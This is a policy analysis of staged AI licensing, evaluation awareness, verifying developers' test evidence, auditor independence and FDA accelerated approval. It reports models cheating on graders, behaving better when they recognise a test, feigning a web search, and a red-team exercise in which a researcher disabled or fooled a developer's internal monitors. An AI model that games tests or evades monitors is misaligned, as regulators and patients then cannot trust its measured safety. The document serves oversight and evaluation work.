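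Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each built to favour a known party, and it identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. They also tested it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model's tendency to follow the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second cheating model changed far less.

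The versions tested had no safety training, so these results don't show that the o3 OpenAI released behaves this way. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear.

Anthropic has found a case in which grading makes a model behave worse. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but did as well as the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did harmful things it otherwise refused to do. Evaluators therefore need to run tests both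 with and without signs of grading.

#### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even if nobody meant to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its basic form, with w as the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's weight,

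change in a trait's average = covariance of w and the trait / average w.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, and each training step multiplies the weight of those answers by 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and dividing it by the average weight of 1.02 gives a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the first step. After 50 such steps, the share is about 97%. Soubki and colleagues used the equation to estimate changes in real language models, and their estimates closely tracked the changes they saw.

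In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a related framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait spread. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

For example, if a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about 100 rounds. With 100 kinds, that falls to about 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis earlier using a mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

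The usual remedy for training to the test is to vary the training. Adding thousands of new situations makes it harder for a model to succeed with narrow tricks, but it may also strengthen the model's tendency to please graders. A regulator shouldn't discourage varied training for this reason, since narrow training has obvious faults, but it also shouldn't treat variety as proof that good behaviour will continue when the model is used without a grader.

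### Falling misalignment scores and rising awareness

Anthropic's automated misalignment scores have fallen as its models have grown, but its newer models' choices are also more often shaped by treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, the report on the model's safety and abilities. For each audit transcript, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test, and a judge scored whether this had shaped a substantive choice. It had done so in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

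cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so the result is tentative.

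If recognition cut misbehaviour to about a fifth, as it did there, a rise in recognition from 36% to 43% would lower the measured rate by about 8% with no change in conduct. Even if recognition eliminated misbehaviour, the fall would be only 11%. Recognition at these levels can't explain a large improvement, but it might explain a small one, such as the 4% fall in the misalignment score between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough because a score isn't a rate and the 43% is for Mythos 5.2. The true share of recognised tests may also be higher, since the investigator's tools can miss some.

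A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. The OpenAI models that respected warnings more often in production than in tests had high rates of metagaming, and OpenAI suspects that the gap depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of obedience may follow a dangerous instruction that it would otherwise refuse. A regulator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

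### Checks an evaluator can make

No single check exposes all of these problems.

| Check | Training to the test | Lucky choice of version | Different behaviour in recognised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and rotating tests | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Tests built from real use | Yes, if the developer hasn't trained on the cases | Yes, if the cases are new | Often |
| Comparison with monitored use | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the model recognises the monitoring |
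| Estimates of evaluation awareness | No | No | Only if they measure its effect on behaviour |
| Examination of internal activity | No | No | Sometimes |

#### Unseen and rotating tests

An evaluator can keep a private set of test cases and replace some of them before each round of testing. If a model does well on the old cases and badly on equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably trained it to pass the test. The evaluator should also run the previous version of the model on the new cases, because otherwise higher scores on an easier set could look like progress. It should limit how often the developer can submit a version, since a developer that submits 20 versions can pick one that scored well by chance, even if the test is secret.

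A model may recognise that it is being tested even if the test has been kept secret. OpenAI notes that one generation of models may find an environment realistic while the next easily spots that it is artificial. Evaluators therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic as well as changing the questions.

#### Tests built from real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, built tests from ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They also asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. The copies classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.38%) and far below the 98.9–100% for ordinary tests.

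The simulation also gave useful forecasts. Across several models, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. Overall, the simulation was no better for this model than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

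The worst forecast, which was wrong by a factor of 21, concerned GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which developers may be able to fix. For coding agents, they used another model to imitate the software tools the agent would call. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original session, the code and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

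The method will probably miss very rare failures, and it can't anticipate uses that earlier users never tried. It also relies on private records, which outside evaluators usually lack. Forecasts based on a public collection of older chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider could still use the public chats to spot a large problem.

#### Comparison with monitored use

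After release, the developer can measure real use in the same way and compare the result with the test. If the renewal agent makes 3 harmful errors per 10,000 invented requests and 9 per 10,000 real ones, the regulator should rely on the second figure. Even monitored use gives an incomplete picture because, as OpenAI points out, when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody can see what would have happened next.

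A model may also behave well only where it expects monitoring. In stage 3 of the renewal agent's licence, the developer should therefore wait until the agent has made its decisions before randomly selecting cases for physicians to review, and nothing in a patient's record should reveal which cases they will see. Otherwise the agent might handle the reviewed cases more safely than the rest.

#### Estimates of evaluation awareness

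Different ways of measuring test awareness give very different results. On one set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, and it reasoned about grading or oversight in 61.9%. When Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of the model directly, the copies identified 99.99% of the cases as tests. The lowest figure leaves out any recognition that the model didn't write down, and the highest measures what the model can recognise when asked. Neither is the recognition rate required for the calculation with 60% and 95%.

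It is more useful to measure how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, by running the same case with and without signs of a test. A sentence like "this is not a test" may itself lead the model to treat the case as a test, so evaluators should prefer small, natural changes, such as replacing a placeholder name or adding the irrelevant details found in a real patient's record.

#### Examination of internal activity

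Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in a model's internal activity that appears when it recognises a test, suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that reports such an experiment. With the pattern suppressed, the model misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally do, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so it is less likely that the model misbehaved more merely because its activity was disrupted.

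This kind of examination can also detect awareness that a model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though nothing in the prompt mentioned grading. But evaluators need deep access to the model, and they can find only the patterns their tools can detect. Developers shouldn't train a model to avoid setting off these tools, because it may learn to hide the pattern.

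### Results that should block a milestone

A regulator should refuse to open the next stage if the system behaves clearly worse when there are no signs of testing or review, even if it has met the required error limit. In stage 2, the renewal agent made 4 harmful errors in 20,000 renewals, just few enough to pass. Suppose an evaluator then runs it twice on 20,000 stored requests, once with a note in each record saying that a physician will check the decision and once without the note. It makes 4 harmful errors with the note and 20 without it, all on different requests. If the note made no difference, the chance that 4 or fewer of the 24 errors would occur in the run with the note would be about 1 in 1,300.

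Without the note, the error rate is 10 in 10,000, twice the limit for stage 2. Most renewals in stage 3 would go out without a physician's check, so patients would probably face a rate closer to this one. The regulator should block the milestone until the developer has found the cause and the agent has passed a test on new cases. Training the agent on the evaluator's 20,000 requests until the difference disappears shouldn't count.

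The milestone should also remain unmet if fresh tests or monitored use show an error rate above the limit, or if the evaluator can't reliably measure the error rate when the model sees no signs of a test. If a model recognises 95% of the tests, for instance, the remaining 5% may be too few to give a reliable rate. The developer should then have to supply more realistic tests or stay at a stage where people check every decision.

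A model's ability to recognise tests shouldn't by itself block a milestone. cheema quotes Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, under which Claude may point out that it might be in a test but should behave consistently either way. A model that identified every test and behaved the same outside them could safely be judged by its score. But the evaluator has to demonstrate that consistency with paired cases, because a model might claim to be consistent just to please a grader.

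## Verifying the developer's evidence

Most of what a regulator knows about the renewal agent comes from its developer, which runs the tests, keeps the logs and pays the physicians who count harmful errors. A developer can misdescribe a test or omit a bad result by mistake, and a dishonest one has a reason to do so deliberately. Before opening the next stage, the regulator should confirm that the tests took place as described, that the developer also reported unfavourable results, that the system patients are using is the one that was licensed, and that the promised safeguards are working.

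The evidence an evaluator can confirm depends on its access. With only the public interface, it can send the agent requests and read the replies, as any patient could. With test access, it can also run the model before release, switch off the safeguards and read the chain of thought. With access to records, it can read logs and unedited reports and interview staff. With employee-like access, it can use the developer's internal systems and watch training and testing as they happen.

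| What to confirm | Evidence | Least access that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took place as described | A test plan filed beforehand, the raw results, and a repeat of some tests | Test access, plus the raw results |
| The developer reported unfavourable results | A complete log of test runs, computing bills, and private interviews with staff | Records |
| Patients are using the licensed system | Fingerprints of the weights, signed configuration records, and spot checks | Records, plus the public interface |
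| The safeguards are working | Planted errors, drills, and attempts to get around the safeguards | Public interface for simple filters, employee-like access for internal monitors |

To check how the developer ran a test, an evaluator should redo the part most likely to be wrong. In stage 1, physicians found 12 harmful errors in 20,000 renewals, and one more would have made the agent fail. Suppose they had missed another 12. If an evaluator re-examined a random 1,000 of the renewals judged harmless, it would have only about a 46% chance of picking any of the missed errors. But if all 12 were among 1,500 renewals for patients with kidney disease, the evaluator would find about 8 by re-examining a random 1,000 of those.

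Missing results are harder to find than wrong ones. The developer can number every test run and send the regulator the number before the run starts, so that any missing result is obvious. It could still run a test without reporting it, but it would have to pay for the computing power. If the developer reports one test that costs about $400 and its computing bill for the month is $2,000, the regulator can ask what the rest paid for.

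A developer can also report weak evidence as if it were conclusive. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about AI that automates research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document. The renewal agent's regulator could look for such gaps by sending requests for forbidden drugs through the public interface. If the filter failed on 2% of requests, one test a day would take 50 days on average to expose the gap, while 20 tests a day would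 have about a 94% chance of exposing it within a week.

Monitors inside the company need a more demanding test. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

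### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, ran its largest check on Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's own research, since a large speed-up could suddenly produce dangerous abilities.

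thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys, code statistics and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive even for METR.

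METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

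METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's access let it include models that the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because faster employees don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

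The 1.9 figure could also be too high or too low. METR may have overestimated the speed-up, because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again recently, which would make the figure too low.

#### The August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

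METR's estimate of about 2 times doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic, because it applies to October and measures growth in capabilities, not the speed of research. The criticism that the acceleration was understated comes from METR's separate review of the August report. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so outsiders can't tell how large the understatement was.

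The review appeared almost twelve weeks after the risk report. A regulator that had opened a new stage in September based on the report would have learned of the problem too late. A progress-based licence should therefore require the outside review before the decision, even though this will sometimes delay a good system.

#### What the redactions hid

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As a result, outsiders can't check what is driving the speed-up or examine the analysis behind METR's statement that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this statement, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

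Anthropic couldn't veto METR's overall conclusions, and METR was free to say which findings depended on redacted evidence. However, METR admits in its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

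Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons for the redactions are plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether they apply to every passage Anthropic removed. The worrying conclusion also doesn't prove that METR was free of influence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like rapid progress.

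These reasons apply to publication, but a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy could still read all 100 pages. thezvi suggests that Congress should do so, using a subpoena. The public could still get some assurance from an evaluator that has seen both versions, as METR had when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR couldn't make such a statement about Anthropic in November. A licence could require either that statement or an unredacted copy for the regulator.

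### Tying a test report to the system in use

An accurate test report is useless if patients are using a different version of the system. The simplest way to identify a version is a cryptographic fingerprint. An algorithm such as SHA-256 converts a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a different one. The evaluator can calculate the fingerprint of the weights it tests and put it in the report, and the regulator can copy it into the licence.

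Comparing fingerprints takes few resources and works now, but it can be too strict. Developers often compress a model before release so that it runs faster, and the compressed file has a new fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The evaluator should therefore test the compressed version.

A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the licensed system. For that, the developer can write a configuration record that lists the fingerprints of the weights, instructions, filters, tools and drug list. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the developer signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. If every renewal carries the record's number, an investigator can later find out which version made a mistake. Software companies already sign their products in this way. (Recent AI discoveries about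 cryptography may eventually require new signature methods, so the licence shouldn't name a particular one.)

A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. The developer could sign a record for version 7 while running version 8. To catch this, the evaluator can keep a sealed copy of version 7 and send the same requests to it and to the live service. If the two versions decide differently on 1% of requests, 500 requests have a 99% chance of revealing the switch. If they differ on only 0.1%, the chance is about 39%. These figures assume that a version always decides the same request the same way, so an agent whose output varies would need repeated runs.

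The requests also have to look ordinary, because a developer could send any request that looks like an inspection to version 7 and all others to version 8. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

Hardware attestation is meant to close this gap. As a machine starts, a chip takes a fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The regulator can compare the fingerprint with the licence without visiting the data centre. Some server processors and AI chips already produce these signed fingerprints. But a developer that owns the machine can take it apart. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to recover secret keys from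 up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases including the keys used for attestation.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers more ambitious uses. Chips might report how much computing power a training run used or which other chips took part, and auditors might test a model without holding its weights. Chips could also be designed not to run without a valid licence. But the paper describes unsolved problems, including tampering by well-resourced attackers, leaks of trade secrets, the variety of chips and networks, and the cost and time needed to build such features at scale.

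| Method | What it shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Two files are identical | Works now |
| Signed configuration record | Who declared which configuration | Works now |
| Spot checks against a sealed copy | The live system decides as the licensed one does | Works now, but can miss small differences |
| Attestation of running software | A particular machine loaded particular software | Available on some chips, but weak against an owner who tampers |
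| Hardware reports on training | How much computing power a run used, and on which chips | Research |

The first three are enough for the renewal agent if an outsider does the spot checks. A frontier developer runs its models on many thousands of chips and has much more to gain from cheating, so the last two would be more useful to its regulator.

### Who should do the checking

A regulator can use a government institute, a licensed private auditor or evaluators embedded in the developer's offices to check the developer's evidence. A government institute can have legal powers to demand records, and it doesn't need the developer's money. But it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and the politicians who oversee it may not want bad news about a successful industry. Governments also get help from outside organizations such as METR, which is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute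 and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

Private auditors can add capacity, and the regulator can revoke a careless firm's licence to audit. The main problem is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy all three changes, with developers paying into the fund.

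Embedded evaluators can see the most, including problems that nobody thought to put in a report. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using them and named the consulting company Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Since 2002, US law has similarly barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would at least avoid having Anthropic pay its evaluators.

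#### Independence without payment

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It relies on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with risks from AI.

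METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a review it disliked, and evaluators who know this may soften their criticism. A licence can remove this threat by requiring the developer to give evaluators access as a condition of its permission to operate. Social ties are harder to regulate in a small field, though evaluators could at least disclose them and stay out of cases that involve friends or partners.

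#### Secrecy and a shortage of skilled people

Evaluators need to hear from staff who know about bad results. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees elsewhere may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator. A licence should specify whom staff may contact and what kinds of information they may share, and forbid retaliation against staff who do so.

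Evaluators who hold a developer's secrets also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator should therefore inspect an evaluator's security before giving the evaluator access to a frontier model's weights.

There are too few evaluators for this work. haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. Their methods are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford says that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If its main estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress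 in that time as it would have made in about 22 weeks at its old pace. Regulators should open no more stages at once than the available evaluators can properly review.

### The auditors required by the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 29, 2026, commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to outside audits, among other things. The White House announced dates on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

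The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. This is narrower than asking whether they are good enough, since a weak control can still work as intended. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement has no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test, no list of auditors, no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement also doesn't prescribe a common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her own company sells this kind of assessment.

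The December deadline also comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm it chose, on terms it negotiated, to check controls for which no agreed minimum exists yet.

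## Deciding to advance, hold or withdraw

At the end of a stage, the regulator uses the verified record of what the system did to decide whether to grant full approval, open the next stage, hold the system where it is or withdraw access. Withdrawing access is the hardest option. American drug regulators have approved some medicines before full proof since 1992, and have often found early access harder to end than to grant.

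### A rule for four findings

| Finding | Decision | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets the final criterion | Grant full approval | The developer proves that the system meets the criterion. To remove the approval later, the regulator needs evidence of a problem |
| The system meets its milestone on time | Open the next stage | The developer proves that it met the milestone and that the next stage's safeguards work. A regulator that still refuses gives written reasons |
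| Progress has stalled, so the system misses its milestone or deadline | Hold exposure at or below its current level, allow one corrected attempt, then end the licence | The developer proves that it has found and corrected the cause |
| Performance is getting worse | Restore full human review or stop use at once, then investigate | The regulator needs only reasonable grounds to act. The developer proves that it is safe to resume |

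If two findings support different decisions, the regulator should take the stricter one. For example, all four of the renewal agent's harmful errors in stage 2 might have come in the last quarter of the stage. The agent would still have met its milestone, but the timing would suggest that its error rate was rising, since the chance of all four errors falling in that quarter at a steady rate is 1 in 256.

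The burden of proof matters because small error counts are often inconclusive. After 4 harmful errors in 20,000 renewals, the agent's true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 4.6 in 10,000. Neither the developer nor the regulator can show which side of the final criterion, 1 in 10,000, the rate falls on, so whichever of them has to prove their case will lose. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which considers the FDA as a model for regulating AI, puts this burden on developers before approval.

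When performance seems to be getting worse, waiting for proof exposes more patients to harmful errors. Suppose physicians review 5,000 renewals in stage 3. At the old rate of 2 harmful errors in 10,000, the agent would make one on average, with about an 8% chance of making three or more. If the rate has risen to 10 in 10,000, the chance of three or more is about 88%, so a regulator that acts at the third error would miss about 12% of such increases. Waiting for a fourth error would reduce the chance of a false alarm to below 5%, but the regulator would then miss about 27%. A false alarm takes up some weeks of physicians' time, so the regulator should restore full review at the third error.

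### The renewal agent after stage 2

With four harmful errors, the agent just meets the stage 2 milestone. If the developer finished within 12 months and the evaluator found nothing else wrong, the regulator should open stage 3. A fifth error would have raised the upper bound on the agent's error rate to 5.3 in 10,000, above the limit of 5. The regulator would then have had to treat progress as stalled, even though the agent had probably improved since stage 1. This strictness is justified because in stage 3 most renewals go out without a physician's check. Improvement is a good reason to allow another attempt, but it doesn't show that the agent is ready for less supervision.

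The evaluator's paired test changes the decision, because the agent made 20 harmful errors in 20,000 requests when its records didn't mention a physician's check. The upper bound is then 14.5 in 10,000, above even the stage 1 limit, so the agent has missed the milestone and goes back to stage 1 under the specimen licence. The developer has to prove that it has corrected the cause, even if the regulator hasn't proved that unsupervised renewals would have injured anyone. If the agent misses the stage 2 milestone again, the licence ends.

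### What happened to drugs approved ahead of proof

The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS crisis. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition because the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If they do, the FDA grants full approval. If they don't, it can withdraw the approval. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. The drugs approved this way include early HIV drugs and Keytruda, a cancer drug that reached patients about three years sooner as a result, according to its manufacturer.

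Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Of these, 29 (63%) had received full approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in confirmatory trials, so at least nine gained full approval without showing either. Some of these drugs may still help. Patients in a trial's comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which makes a survival benefit harder to detect.

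Many conversions also relied on another surrogate measure. If a drug wins early approval by shrinking tumours and full approval by delaying their growth, nobody has checked whether either effect helps patients live longer. Cliff says in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it grants full approval, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug. The renewal agent's regulator would have the same problem if it accepted agreement with physicians in place of the final criterion.

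Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020. About 45% took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, 68% of them from three approvals, and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per added year.

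The 45% may be somewhat too high, because Naci and colleagues counted ambiguous prescriptions as being for the use with a survival benefit. But the gains were still concentrated in three approvals, and the FDA couldn't have known in advance which three would matter most, so it had to admit many candidates. The scheme's value therefore depends heavily on how quickly the FDA removes the others.

Slow progress is a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won full approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a stalled developer just needs more time to produce good results.

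#### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on an intermediate measure and required a further trial to confirm that it helped. The results of that trial, which included about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. About 11% of the women who received Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo, and their babies did no better.

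The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including about four after the trial failed. Distributors and clinics still had some of the drug when the approval was withdrawn.

#### The 2022 reforms

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start confirmatory trials before approval. It also created a faster withdrawal procedure and made companies report on their trials about every 180 days instead of every year. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, an FDA official told a conference that before the law, the agency "couldn't say no" to a drug that met the other criteria but whose study wasn't done.

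Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials sooner. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had such trials under way or complete. The evidence on withdrawal is thinner, because companies have contested only three withdrawals. The first, of Avastin for breast cancer, took 11 months, and the second, of Makena, took 30. The third, of the blood-cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months under the new procedure. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, still called it "arduous".

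Kaltenboeck and colleagues also report 25 withdrawals of cancer uses since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. But the FDA had begun its effort to remove such uses before the law changed, and most companies withdrew voluntarily at its request. The paper cites an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when the FDA approved the drugs, part of the fall is due to shorter follow-up, because a drug approved in 2018 couldn't have taken nine years to be withdrawn by 2024.

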